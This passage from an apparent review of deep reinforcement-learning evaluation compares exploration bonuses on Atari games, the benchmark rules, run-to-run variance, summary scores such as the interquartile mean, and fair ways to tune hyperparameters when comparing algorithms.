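| Solaris | 1,793 | 1,684 | 1,623 | 1,252 | 1,470 | 3,025 |
| Venture | 1,592 | 1,555 | 1,356 | 1,537 | 1,556 | 1,646 |

Simple random moves beat all four bonuses on Gravitar, Solaris and Venture, and no bonus gave a clear gain on the other three games. Tuning a bonus on Montezuma's Revenge therefore did little to improve its results on hard games in general.

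On Venture, the benefit of RND depended heavily on the base agent. RND raised the score of Burda and colleagues' PPO from 0 to 1,859, but Rainbow already scored 1,592 without a bonus, which left little room for improvement. Ali Taïga and colleagues point out that these games were labelled hard because DQN with $\epsilon$-greedy exploration did badly on them, and stronger agents do not always struggle on the same games.

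### All 60 games

On the full set, noisy networks were the only method to improve clearly on $\epsilon$-greedy. Counting the games on which each method's final average was higher or lower than the baseline's gives this result:

| Method | Higher | Lower | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| RND | 25 | 34 | 1 |
| CTS | 18 | 41 | 1 |
| PixelCNN | 24 | 33 | 3 |
| ICM | 22 | 36 | 2 |
| Noisy networks | 44 | 16 | 0 |

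Many of these margins are small, and five seeds are too few to settle them, but some losses are too large to dismiss. Compared with $\epsilon$-greedy, CTS scored 0 against 75,946 on Elevator Action, RND scored 2,675 against 12,578 on Chopper Command, and ICM scored 32 against 2,153 on the racing game Enduro. There were also large gains, such as on Tennis, where both pseudo-count methods scored 23 and $\epsilon$-greedy scored about zero.

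An exploration bonus can lower an agent's score because it changes what the agent is trying to maximise. Even when points are easy to find, the agent may spend its time on unfamiliar screens that lead to no points.

### New tuning games and longer runs

Tuning on Montezuma's Revenge might have caused these losses, since a game with such rare rewards may favour a large bonus. Ali Taïga and colleagues therefore retuned CTS and RND, the two methods they found most sensitive, on Pong, Asterix, Seaquest, Q\*bert and Breakout. CTS improved on the tuning games. On Seaquest, its lead over $\epsilon$-greedy, measured over all of training, grew from 120% to 140%. Both methods still did well on Montezuma's Revenge, but neither improved on easy games outside the tuning set.

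The chosen settings make this less surprising. RND's best weight was still 0.00005, so retuning left the RND agent unchanged. The best weight for CTS fell from 0.0005 to 0.0001. Both weights were the smallest values in the second search, so even smaller bonuses might have done better on these games. As the weight approaches zero, though, the agent becomes the $\epsilon$-greedy baseline.

The researchers also continued training to one billion frames on the hard-exploration games and on five games that the designers of the Atari benchmark had set aside for tuning. Scores kept rising on the easier games. On the hard ones they mostly levelled off or fell, and only RND on Montezuma's Revenge gained from the extra training. The researchers suspect that the bonus fades once an agent stops making progress, leaving it little reason to explore. They concede that settings tuned for a billion frames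 would probably do better, so this experiment shows that the 200-million-frame settings do not scale, but is weaker evidence about the bonuses themselves.

### What the Rainbow test left out

In the 2019 paper, Ali Taïga and colleagues acknowledged that they had used only RND's basic bonus, without the supporting techniques that Burda and colleagues had found important. These included the critic with separate outputs for the game's rewards and the bonus, and a step that divides the bonus by a running estimate of its typical size.

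They replied that the same techniques might well help the other bonuses too, and left the question to future work. That is a fair defence of the ranking among bonuses, since most of the techniques are not specific to RND, but a weaker one of the comparison with $\epsilon$-greedy, which has no bonus to improve. The scaling step matters most here because it is meant to let one weight work across many games. Raw prediction error can be much larger in one game than in another, so a weight tuned on Montezuma's Revenge could easily be wrong elsewhere.

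Rainbow may also have made the bonuses partly redundant. Ali Taïga and colleagues suggest that prioritised replay can have some of the same effect as a bonus, because it lets the agent train often on a rare but important event. This could explain Rainbow's good scores on Venture without a bonus. However, prioritised replay cannot help the agent reach a place it has never visited, and the experiment did not test their suggestion.

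A replay buffer causes another problem for bonuses because a bonus shrinks as the agent revisits a place. The bonus stored with an old transition is soon out of date unless the program recomputes it. PPO avoids this because it discards each rollout after a few passes.

### The same test on PPO

Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, compared PPO with and without RND on 61 Atari games, using at least five seeds. They used the single bonus weight that worked best across the games. The probability that PPO with RND would beat plain PPO was 0.49 (confidence interval 0.46 to 0.52), no better than chance. PPO, like Rainbow, therefore did not improve across Atari when given an exploration bonus.

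Tuning the bonus weight for each game did not fully solve the problem. Chen and colleagues tried several weights on a few games and found none that helped consistently. A bonus about as large as the game's rewards greatly improved RND on James Bond, supposedly an easy game for exploration, but made RND worse on Yars' Revenge.

The paper's own method, EIPO (Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization), adjusts the balance between the game's rewards and the exploration bonus during training. It trains one policy on both and another on the game's rewards alone. The algorithm gives the game's rewards more weight when the first policy earns fewer points than the second, and less weight when it earns more. PPO with EIPO and RND had a 0.65 probability of beating plain PPO, and it roughly matched RND on the games where RND had helped. EIPO's gains were less consistent when ICM supplied the bonus, so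 the method may still need tuning for each kind of bonus.

Mahankali, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Random Latent Exploration for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran a similar test on 57 games with a feedforward PPO agent and five seeds. Neither RND nor noisy networks consistently improved on plain PPO. Mahankali and colleagues suggest that RND may have done worse than in Chen and colleagues' tests because the feedforward agent had no memory, while Chen and colleagues used agents with an LSTM layer. Training length may also matter, because most of Mahankali and colleagues' runs stopped at 40 million frames, about a fiftieth of the usual length in the RND paper.

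Noisy networks beat $\epsilon$-greedy on 44 of 60 games with Rainbow but gave PPO no consistent gain, so an exploration method that helps Rainbow does not necessarily help PPO. One possible reason is that PPO already explores by sampling from its policy, while Rainbow without noisy networks explores only through occasional random moves.

Mahankali and colleagues propose giving the agent a different random reward function in each stretch of play and telling the policy which one is active. This method beat plain PPO, RND and noisy networks across the 57 games but did not help on Montezuma's Revenge. Both PPO studies came from the same MIT laboratory, which introduced an alternative to RND in each and so had less reason than Ali Taïga and colleagues to get the best results from RND.

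### Equal weights and equal searches

Researchers now often test several bonuses on one PPO agent, but they handle the bonus settings differently. *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares four methods on a PPO agent with default settings. *Information-Based Exploration via Random Features for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives every method the same bonus weight, 0.5. *JAXenstein* (2026), a benchmark of first-person environments, lists six combinations of settings to try for RND and six for ICM.

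Using the same weight for every bonus is fair only if the bonuses have the same scale. In the Rainbow study, the best weights ranged from 0.00005 for RND to 0.1 for PixelCNN, a factor of 2,000. Any shared weight in that range would have been far from the best value for at least one of them. Tuning each bonus separately, with searches of equal size, avoids this problem.

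## Game rules, random seeds and summary scores

Rainbow can get very different scores under different rules. On a scale where the human world record is 100%, its published scores have a median of 4.20% over 58 Atari games. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, retrained it under stricter rules and got 2.61%. This 1.59-point drop is almost as large as the 1.8-point gap they found between DQN and Rainbow under the same rules.

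### The rules of an Atari test

In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues proposed a common set of rules. Toromanoff and colleagues extended these rules into SABER (Standardized Atari Benchmark for Reinforcement learning). The table compares both with the rules used for Rainbow's original scores.

| Rule | Rainbow paper | Machado and colleagues | SABER |
|---|---|---|---|
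| Randomness | Up to 30 idle moves at the start | Sticky actions | Sticky actions |
| Training episode ends | When the agent loses a life | At game over | At game over |
| Available actions | Those with an effect in the game | All 18 | All 18 |
| Time limit | 30 minutes | 5 minutes | None, but 5 minutes without reward ends the game |
| Reported score | Best saved network, tested separately | Last 100 training episodes | 100 consecutive training episodes |

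Sticky actions compensate for the Atari 2600's lack of any source of randomness. Without them, the same moves always lead to the same result, so an agent can score well by memorising moves without using the screen. Machado and colleagues demonstrated this with the Brute, a program that stores the sequences of moves it has tried, follows the best one and occasionally tries a random change. In an earlier test, it beat the best learning algorithm of the time on 45 of 55 games.

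With sticky actions, on each frame the game ignores the agent's new move with probability 0.25 and repeats the previous one. A new move takes effect immediately 75% of the time, one frame late about 19% of the time and two frames late about 5% of the time. If the agent chooses a move every four frames, about one move in 256 never takes effect. The table shows average scores after 50 million frames, from 24 runs of the Brute and five of DQN per game.

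| Game | Brute, no randomness | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, no randomness | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

The Brute, which memorises moves, beat DQN on Asterix and Space Invaders without randomness but lost to it on all five games with sticky actions. DQN's scores changed by at most 11%, so sticky actions penalise memorised moves far more than skilled play.

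Idle moves at the start offer weaker protection because they change only the starting position. After that, the game is as predictable as before, and on Freeway idle moves have no effect. Another option is to replace some of the agent's moves with random ones, but in Q\*bert a single wrong move can send the player off the edge of a pyramid. Researchers disagree about whether training must include randomness. Go-Explore, an exploration algorithm, reached a record score on Montezuma's Revenge by training without it. Toromanoff and colleagues require the same conditions in training and testing because they consider this closer to realistic tasks.

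Ending a training episode when the agent loses a life can teach it to avoid dying, but it gives the agent information that other agents may not have. Bellemare and colleagues noted that it can also lower scores. Without this signal, an agent that has not learned to press the button that starts games such as Breakout can fill its replay buffer with useless experience.

Limiting the agent to the useful moves in each game also gives it knowledge about that game. The list of useful moves has changed between versions of the Atari software, which has made Breakout results hard to reproduce.

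The time limit matters most in games where a good agent never dies, because its score grows in proportion to the time allowed. A 30-minute limit can give six times the score of a 5-minute limit. Toromanoff and colleagues consider PPO's published 2.3 million points on Atlantis almost certainly impossible within 30 minutes. The likely explanation is that OpenAI's PPO program let episodes run past the limit, as Hundal and colleagues later found.

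Removing the time limit exposes faults in the emulator. Battle Zone sometimes freezes, after which 20 hours of random moves neither score a point nor end the game. SABER therefore ends an episode after five minutes without reward. On Asterix, the score counter rolls over at one million points, so a nearly perfect agent can finish with any score between zero and one million and appear worse than a weaker agent.

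Papers also differ in which score they report. The DQN and Rainbow papers tested the agent at intervals during training and reported the score of the best saved version. Reporting the best score hides any later collapse, and the highest of several noisy scores is usually partly luck. When Machado and colleagues trained DQN on 60 games and compared its scores at four checkpoints, the score after 200 million frames was the highest in only 35 games.

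They recommend the average over the last 100 training episodes, which favors agents that play well while they learn. Someone who only wants a finished agent may reasonably prefer a separate test of the final policy. The choice of score can change how algorithms rank, as it did for PPO and ACER in the PPO paper.

### Rainbow against human world records

The human scores usually used as a reference on Atari are a weak standard. If they count as 100%, Rainbow's median score is about 200% and the median human world record is about 4,400%. Toromanoff and colleagues therefore set the world records as 100%. They trained Rainbow for 200 million frames per game and measured its scores under three time limits.

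| Time limit | Median | Mean | Games above the world record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 2.35% | 14.86% | 0 |
| 30 minutes | 2.61% | 17.09% | 1 |
| None | 2.83% | 24.54% | 3 |

Moving from a 5-minute limit to none raised the mean by 65% and the median by 20%, with no change to the training algorithm.

Toromanoff and colleagues also proposed a new agent, Rainbow-IQN, which replaces Rainbow's distributional learning with a newer version. Without a time limit, Rainbow-IQN reached a median of 3.13%, 0.3 points higher than Rainbow. The stricter rules had lowered Rainbow's published median by 1.59 points, about five times as much.

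That drop has several possible causes, because sticky actions, the life signal, the action set, the way of reporting scores and the program all changed together. Most games also had only one run. On 14 games with five runs each, the median's standard deviation across runs was about 0.2 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the drop but could explain much of Rainbow-IQN's gain. The test did not include PPO or A2C. Still, a paper that takes Rainbow's score from the original publication and tests its own PPO agent under the stricter rules probably favours Rainbow.

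### Seeds, networks and programs

A seed determines the network's initial weights and the agent's exploratory moves, and in Rainbow it also determines which stored transitions the agent trains on. Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, measured how seeds, network architectures and implementations affected results on simulated robots. They tested PPO, its predecessor TRPO, and two other policy-gradient algorithms, DDPG and ACKTR. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, wrongly replaces ACKTR in this list with TD3 and SAC, which did not appear until 2018.

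Henderson and colleagues trained TRPO ten times on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, changing only the random seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves differed so much that, by a standard statistical test, the probability of a gap that large arising by chance was 0.0016.

Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, and in some of these splits the two averages will differ widely by chance. The experiment therefore shows how far apart two five-run averages of one algorithm can be, but not how far apart they usually are. Five runs or fewer were common in published work. Henderson and colleagues add that some papers report only the best few of several runs, and cite the A3C paper by Mnih and colleagues as an example.

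The choice of program mattered even more. The table shows TRPO's average score over five runs of two million steps, with the same settings in three programs.

| TRPO program | Hopper | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Original code | 2,674 | 1,939 |
| rllab | 1,303 | 834 |
| OpenAI Baselines | 2,828 | 205 |

OpenAI's program was the best of the three on one robot and the worst on the other.

Network size could also determine whether PPO learned at all. On Hopper, PPO scored 2,790 with two policy layers of 64 units and 61 with layers of 400 and 300 units. Each update changed the larger network's policy about 34 times as much, by a standard measure of the distance between policies. Henderson and colleagues suggest that the larger network may need a different clipping limit or learning rate. Similarly, Xie and colleagues later found that PPO with unchanged settings fails to control its updates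 on deeper networks.

### One hundred runs per game

Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured the variation between runs on Atari. They trained DQN and Rainbow 100 times each on five games, for 50 million steps with sticky actions. They measured spread as the gap between the 95th- and 5th-percentile runs, as a percentage of the range between the game's minimum and maximum scores. The table gives averages over the five games.

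| | DQN, all of training | Rainbow, all of training | DQN, last 500,000 steps | Rainbow, last 500,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5th-percentile run | 11.1% | 48.8% | 8.2% | 60.7% |
| Median run | 23.2% | 56.7% | 20.9% | 71.8% |
| 95th-percentile run | 28.4% | 63.2% | 31.8% | 81.5% |
| Spread | 17.4 points | 14.3 points | 23.6 points | 20.8 points |

On average, a poor run of Rainbow beat a good run of DQN, so a few runs are enough to rank these two algorithms. Detecting smaller differences takes many more runs. Over all of training, the standard deviation between runs was 5.3 points for DQN and 4.3 for Rainbow. With three runs of each algorithm on one game, the standard error of the difference between their averages would be about 4 points, so a 5-point lead could easily be due to chance.

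Tanaka and Mahmood distinguish this spread from the error bars in most papers, which show how precisely the researchers know the average. Those bars shrink as the number of runs grows, while the spread stays the same. After 100 runs, the uncertainty about DQN's average is about half a point, but a new run can still differ from that average by 10 points.

They also trained PPO and SAC, another actor-critic algorithm, 100 times on each of 59 simulated-robot tasks. Only about 32% of the results were compatible with a normal distribution, the bell curve that a standard deviation summarises well. On one pendulum task, about 30% of the PPO runs failed, and all of these fell outside the usual band of one standard deviation around the mean. Burda and colleagues suspected a similar split between runs on Montezuma's Revenge. Normalising the layers of PPO's network reduced the spread of its results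 on the robot tasks, but the study did not train PPO on Atari.

Studies still commonly use small numbers of runs. *RLDISCOVER* (2026), which uses a language model to search for better reinforcement learning algorithms, reports that six of nine gains on robot tasks were smaller than the combined spread between seeds, with three seeds per task. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) found that results varied more between configurations than between seeds over its full search, although the two kinds of variation were comparable among the best quarter of configurations.

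### Mean, median and interquartile mean

Papers that test agents on dozens of games usually reduce the results to one number. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, argue that the usual choices, the mean and median human-normalised scores, are both poor. A few games can dominate the mean. Two well-known agents score above 50 on James Bond, or 50 times the human reference, which alone adds about 0.9 to a mean over 55 games. An agent could score zero on nearly half the games without changing the median, which also varies a lot between repeated experiments.

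Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean, the mean score of the middle half of runs pooled across all games. The invented scores below show how the ranking of two algorithms can depend on the choice of summary score. Each algorithm plays six games with three seeds per game, and a score of 1 is human level.

| Game | Algorithm A | Algorithm B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 |
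| 2 | 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 | 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 | 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 |
| 4 | 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 | 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 |
| 5 | 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 | 1.2, 1.3, 1.4 |
| 6 | 9, 10, 11 | 2, 3, 4 |

Each algorithm has 18 runs. A quarter of 18 is 4.5, so the calculation drops four runs at each end and gives the next one half weight. For algorithm A this gives

$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{2}(0.5) + 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.7 + 0.7 + 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.9 + 0.9 + \tfrac{1}{2}(1.0)}{9} = 0.75$$

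| Summary | Algorithm A | Algorithm B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.22 | 1.30 |
| Median of the game averages | 0.75 | 1.05 |
| Interquartile mean | 0.75 | 1.05 |
| Average shortfall below human level | 0.29 | 0.11 |

Algorithm A has the higher mean only because of game 6. Algorithm B has the higher interquartile mean, which excludes all of A's runs on that game. Both summaries are valid. B is the better choice for an unfamiliar game, since it wins five of the six games, but A is far better for games like game 6.

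The interquartile mean has a serious drawback for hard games. It discards the bottom quarter of runs, which usually includes those that score near zero, so an agent can fail on all seven hard-exploration games with little or no effect on this score. BTR's interquartile mean is far above Rainbow's, for example, although BTR did worse on Montezuma's Revenge. Agarwal and colleagues also suggest two measures that reflect such failures: the average shortfall below human level, which they call the optimality gap, and the average of the bottom quarter of runs.

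A performance profile plots, for every score $\tau$, the share of runs that exceed it, so the results need not be reduced to a single number. In the invented example, 22% of A's runs and 50% of B's are above human level, but 17% of A's runs and none of B's are above five times human level. The two curves cross, so which algorithm is better depends on the score the reader cares about. Agarwal and colleagues found such a crossing between Rainbow and IQN, an agent with a newer form of distributional learning. IQN had more runs above twice human level, while Rainbow had more runs above lower scores.

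They recommend a stratified bootstrap to show the uncertainty in a summary score. For each game, the method randomly draws as many runs as the experiment had, allowing repeats, so algorithm A's scores on game 1 might become 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4. It then recalculates the summary and repeats the process thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval. The method works with about ten runs per game, but with three the intervals are too narrow. An interval for a single game needs at least 20 to 30 runs, far more than most papers on Montezuma's Revenge provide.

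### Published gains that shrank or reversed

Agarwal and colleagues applied these tools to the 100,000-step Atari test, with 100 runs per game for each agent on all 26 games. Estimating the median reliably took 50 to 100 runs, but most published results used three or five. Even with identical seeds, two sets of 100 runs had only weakly related scores, because graphics processors do not repeat a calculation exactly.

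Several published gains did not hold up:

- **CURL** adds an image-matching task to Rainbow. Its published median was higher than that of the Rainbow retuned by van Hasselt and colleagues, but it used the highest of ten evaluations during training. Under the same procedure, the retuned Rainbow scored far above CURL's published result. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the retuned Rainbow is the better agent.
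- **SUNRISE**, which combines several networks, reported the best of eight configurations for each game. Agarwal and colleagues imitated this on the retuned Rainbow with a dummy setting that had no effect, and much of SUNRISE's lead disappeared.
- **Kielak's Rainbow** had a higher published median than that of van Hasselt and colleagues, but the order may be the reverse. Agarwal and colleagues had to write their own versions of both agents, and they used 10-step returns instead of 20 for the latter, so this result is less certain.

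At 200 million frames, the confidence intervals of M-IQN, another variant of DQN, overlapped heavily with those of Rainbow, which M-IQN had been claimed to beat. The intervals of C51 and DQN also overlapped heavily with each other once DQN used the Adam optimiser. On Procgen, several algorithms that had been claimed to beat another had only a 50–70% chance of doing so on a randomly chosen game.

Two algorithms can differ in performance even when their confidence intervals overlap. With 5 to 15 runs per game, SPR, an agent that also learns to predict its own future features, showed no significant lead over the retuned Rainbow. It showed a clear lead when Agarwal and colleagues used more runs.

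## Giving each algorithm an equal chance through tuning

An algorithm that researchers tune with fifty configurations will usually outscore an identical copy that they tune with five. Suppose that scores vary across configurations as a normal distribution. The best of several random tries then lies above the average by an amount that depends only on the number of tries. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives the values:

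| Configurations tried | 1 | 5 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected lead of the best over the average, in standard deviations | 0 | 1.16 | 1.87 | 2.25 |

If each method's configurations average a human-normalised score of 100% with a standard deviation of 20 points, the best of five should reach about 123% and the best of fifty about 145%. Researchers who tried fifty configurations of their own method and five of the baseline would therefore report a 22-point lead due entirely to the extra tuning.

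Real scores seldom follow a bell curve because many configurations fail. Whatever the distribution, the best of many tries tends to beat the best of a few. *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance* (2018) found the same effect in supervised learning and argues against reporting only the single best model.

### New seeds for the final score

Part of a winning score is luck, because a configuration can win the search with a favourable seed. Suppose the configurations' true scores have a standard deviation of 3 points, and each measured score includes random error with a standard deviation of 4 points. The variance of the measured scores is then 9 + 16 = 25, so on average only 9/25 of a winner's measured lead is real.

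| Lead over the average configuration | Best of 5 | Best of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Score measured during the search | 5.8 | 11.2 |
| Same configuration on new seeds | 2.1 | 4.0 |

New seeds remove the luck, which accounts for 7.2 of the 11.2 points for the best of fifty. The longer search still leads by 2 points on new seeds, so a fair comparison also needs searches of equal length.

Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, call the luck maximisation bias. If $\bar G_h$ is the measured average score of configuration $h$, then

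$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_h \bar G_h\right] \ge \max_h \mathbb{E}\left[\bar G_h\right]$$

They imagine a search over 1,000 identical configurations. The reported best score rises with every copy added, although the algorithm never changes.

Hyperparameters that work well on the tuning seed can do much worse on new seeds. Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023), in *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, tuned PPO on Acrobot, a small task in which a two-jointed arm must swing itself up. Lower scores are better. With a budget of ten full training runs, the search tool DEHB found settings that scored 71 on the tuning seed and 341 on ten new seeds. The settings found by random search scored 78 and 137. Testing each configuration on three seeds during tuning nearly closed the gap for random search (88 and 99) but not for DEHB (76 and 381).

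Testing the winning configuration on new seeds discards the runs used for the search, and the error margin of the final score ignores the chance that the search picked a mediocre configuration. Patterson and colleagues suggest repeatedly resampling the runs already collected, picking a winner each time, and reporting the average and spread of the winners' scores.

When two laboratories have searched by different amounts, there is a way to compare them without new experiments. *Show Your Work* (2019), a paper on language processing, proposes reporting the expected best score as a function of the number of configurations tried. If a random search gave $B$ scores, sorted from the lowest $v_1$ to the highest $v_B$, the expected best of $n$ tries is approximately

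$$\sum_{i=1}^{B} v_i\left[\left(\frac{i}{B}\right)^n - \left(\frac{i-1}{B}\right)^n\right]$$

If four configurations scored 10, 20, 40 and 80, the expected best score when sampling them with replacement is 37.5 for one try, 51.9 for two and 66.1 for four. A reader can then compare two algorithms' expected best scores over ten tries each, even if one search was much longer.

### Four ways to choose the settings

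The easiest approach is to run every algorithm with its published defaults, as Juliani and colleagues did on Obstacle Tower. Patterson and colleagues consider this reasonable for someone choosing between two programs, but it is a poor test of the algorithms themselves, because defaults suit the benchmark they were tuned on. In their example, a researcher invents a simple agent called DeepQ and compares it on the small game Lunar Lander with a downloaded DQN whose settings came from another task. DeepQ seems far better until the researcher retunes DQN, which greatly improves DQN's score.

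At the other extreme, researchers can tune every algorithm separately for each game. This suits someone who cares about a single game and can simulate it with little compute, but it needs many runs and gives the largest advantage to whoever searches most. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2024), in *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often such tuning ranks algorithms wrongly. They ran four value-based algorithms on six small tasks, with 250 runs of every configuration, and treated the ranking in the full data as correct. They then simulated 10,000 papers that each used only a few of the runs. The table shows the results.

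| Runs per configuration | Acrobot | Cliff World | Lunar Lander | Cartpole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 47% | 54% | 16% | 7% |
| 10 | 31% | 19% | 7% | 0% |
| 30 | 22% | 14% | 1% | 0% |
| 100 | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Their alternative is to tune one configuration for all games. Researchers run every configuration a few times on every game, put the scores on a common scale, choose the configuration with the highest average, and test it again with many new runs. The common scale replaces each score with the share of all runs on that game, across every algorithm and configuration, that scored lower.

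With only three runs per configuration, the overall ranking of the four algorithms was correct in all 10,000 simulated papers. The procedure took 1,762 processor hours, including 1,100 for the 250 final runs per game. Tuning each game separately with ten runs per configuration took 2,208 hours and still produced the errors in the table. Using a single configuration can also expose weaknesses. DeepQ looked reliable when tuned for each task, but with one configuration for all six, it did worse than random play on Cliff World and Lunar Lander.

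Under this standard, rankings on individual games are still unreliable because the search uses few runs. The scale also keeps only the order of the scores, so on Venture, where many agents score zero, moving from 0 to 100 points could count for more than moving from 100 to 1,500.

Researchers could save computing time by tuning on a few games and testing on the rest. The designers of the Atari benchmark suggested tuning on five. But when Patterson and colleagues (2024) tuned on two randomly chosen tasks out of six, the ranking of the algorithms changed a lot from one simulated paper to the next, even with 100 runs per configuration. The problem may be milder on Atari, because most Atari games differ less obviously from one another than those six tasks do. Still, Obando-Ceron and colleagues found that the best settings vary between Atari games too.

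In *Evaluating the Performance of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Jordan, Chandak and colleagues (2020) object to tuning altogether. A tuned score does not reflect the effort spent finding the settings, so it favours algorithms that work only after a long search. As an extreme case, they describe an algorithm that treats every weight of its policy as a hyperparameter. Tuning would eventually find the best policy, and the algorithm would look perfect without learning anything.

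One way to give each algorithm an equal chance is to draw its settings at random from fixed ranges for every run and average the results, so that it scores well only if most reasonable settings work. A test of this method compared 11 algorithms on 15 small environments, with 10,000 runs each. PPO came last with a score of 0.051, but its confidence interval ran from 0.017 to 0.175, and PPO could not be reliably distinguished from any of the algorithms ranked third to tenth. Only two algorithms, both of which adapt their own learning rates, were clearly ahead. All the algorithms performed nearly optimally when tuned well.

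Those results are weak evidence about PPO on Atari, because every agent on the continuous tasks used a simple linear model instead of a neural network. Researchers also still influence the outcome under this method, by choosing the ranges instead of the settings. A range that includes many absurd learning rates will lower any algorithm's average, and few users would pick their settings blindly. The method also takes far too much computing time for hard games. Clark and colleagues reported 35 hours for one Rainbow run, so 10,000 runs would take one graphics processor 40 years per game.

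Tuning one configuration per algorithm and using it on all the hard games seems the best compromise for comparing PPO, A2C and Rainbow. It corrects unsuitable defaults and favors algorithms that do not need a new search for every game.

### Fixing every setting by rule

An algorithm is fully specified when a rule fixes every one of its settings, so that the user has nothing left to choose. Jordan and colleagues call such an algorithm complete. It needs only basic information about the environment, such as the number of actions. The rule can take several forms:

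- A constant, such as a discount factor of 0.99 on every game.
- A formula, such as the one with which Cobbe and colleagues lowered the learning rate for wider networks.
- A random draw from a stated range.
- A search that the algorithm carries out itself.

A built-in search has to fit inside the training budget. An agent that has 200 million frames and uses 50 million to try out learning rates has 150 million left for learning the game. Patterson and colleagues (2023) use "fully-specified algorithm" more narrowly, to mean an algorithm with one fixed configuration.

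By this definition, the published Rainbow is fully specified only for Atari with clipped rewards. Its range of predicted returns does not suit games with larger rewards, so researchers had to change it for Sonic and Procgen. A paper that tests "Rainbow" on a new game therefore also tests a particular choice of range.

The algorithms also differ in how many settings a user might have to choose. Adkins, Bowling and White (2024), in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, counted 16 for DQN, 25 for Rainbow, 24 for PPO and 11 for A3C, excluding network design. Trying three values of every setting in all combinations would take about 177,000 configurations for A3C and 282 billion for PPO. Patterson and colleagues therefore recommend giving every algorithm the same total number of configurations, rather than the same number of values per setting. For example,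 an algorithm with one setting might get six values of it, while an algorithm with two settings might get three values of one combined with two of the other.

### Measuring how much tuning an algorithm needs

Adkins and colleagues measure directly how much an algorithm gains from separate tuning for each environment. They first rescale the average score $\hat p$ of algorithm $\omega$ with configuration $h$ in environment $e$:

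$$\Gamma(\omega, e, h) = \frac{\hat p - p_5}{p_{95} - p_5}$$

Here $p_5$ and $p_{95}$ are the 5th and 95th percentiles of all scores observed in that environment. The hyperparameter sensitivity is then

$$\Phi(\omega) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}|}\sum_{e} \max_h \Gamma(\omega, e, h) \;-\; \max_h \frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}|}\sum_{e} \Gamma(\omega, e, h)$$

The left-hand term is the average score when each environment gets its own best configuration, and the right-hand term is the average score of the best single configuration. These invented scores show the calculation:

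| Configuration | Game 1 | Game 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.60 |
| Y | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.60 |
| Z | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.65 |

Tuning for each game would pick X for game 1 and Y for game 2, with an average score of 0.85. The best single configuration, Z, averages 0.65. The sensitivity is the difference, 0.20, which is how much a paper's average score would fall if it used one configuration for all games instead of tuning for each.

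Two algorithms can have the same sensitivity even if one needs a new learning rate for each game and the other needs new values for a dozen settings. The other measure, effective hyperparameter dimensionality, counts the settings that must change between environments to keep 95% of the fully tuned score. If $h^*$ is the best single configuration, $h^e$ the configuration chosen for environment $e$, and $n(\omega)$ the number of settings, the measure is

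$$d(\omega) = n(\omega) - \max_{\{h^e\}} \sum_{i=1}^{n(\omega)} \mathbf{1}\left[h^e_i = h^*_i \text{ for all } e\right]$$

where the chosen configurations must satisfy

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}|}\sum_{e} \Gamma(\omega, e, h^e) \ge 0.95 \cdot \frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}|}\sum_{e} \max_h \Gamma(\omega, e, h)$$

The sum counts the settings that can keep their shared value in every game. If PPO kept 95% of its score when only the learning rate changed from game to game, its dimensionality would be 1.

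Adkins and colleagues applied both measures to PPO on five simulated robots. They compared plain PPO with versions that normalise some quantity during training, a step that many researchers expect to make tuning easier. For each version, they tried 625 combinations of four settings: the learning rates of the actor and the critic, the entropy bonus and $\lambda$. They ran each combination 200 times on each robot, for a total of 4.3 million runs.

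| Change to PPO | Score when tuned per robot | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Normalising advantages within each minibatch | Higher | Higher, by less than the score |
| Scaling advantages by the spread of returns (two versions) | Higher | Higher, by more than the score |
| Compressing the critic's targets | Lower | Possibly slightly higher |
| Normalising observations (two versions) | Little change | Possibly slightly lower |

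None of the changes to PPO both raised the score and lowered the sensitivity to its settings. All three ways of normalising advantages raised the score and the sensitivity, so part of their benefit appears only when someone tunes PPO for each robot. The ranking could also depend on how many settings the researchers tuned for each robot. As that number grew, plain PPO swapped places with one of the versions that scale advantages by the spread of returns.

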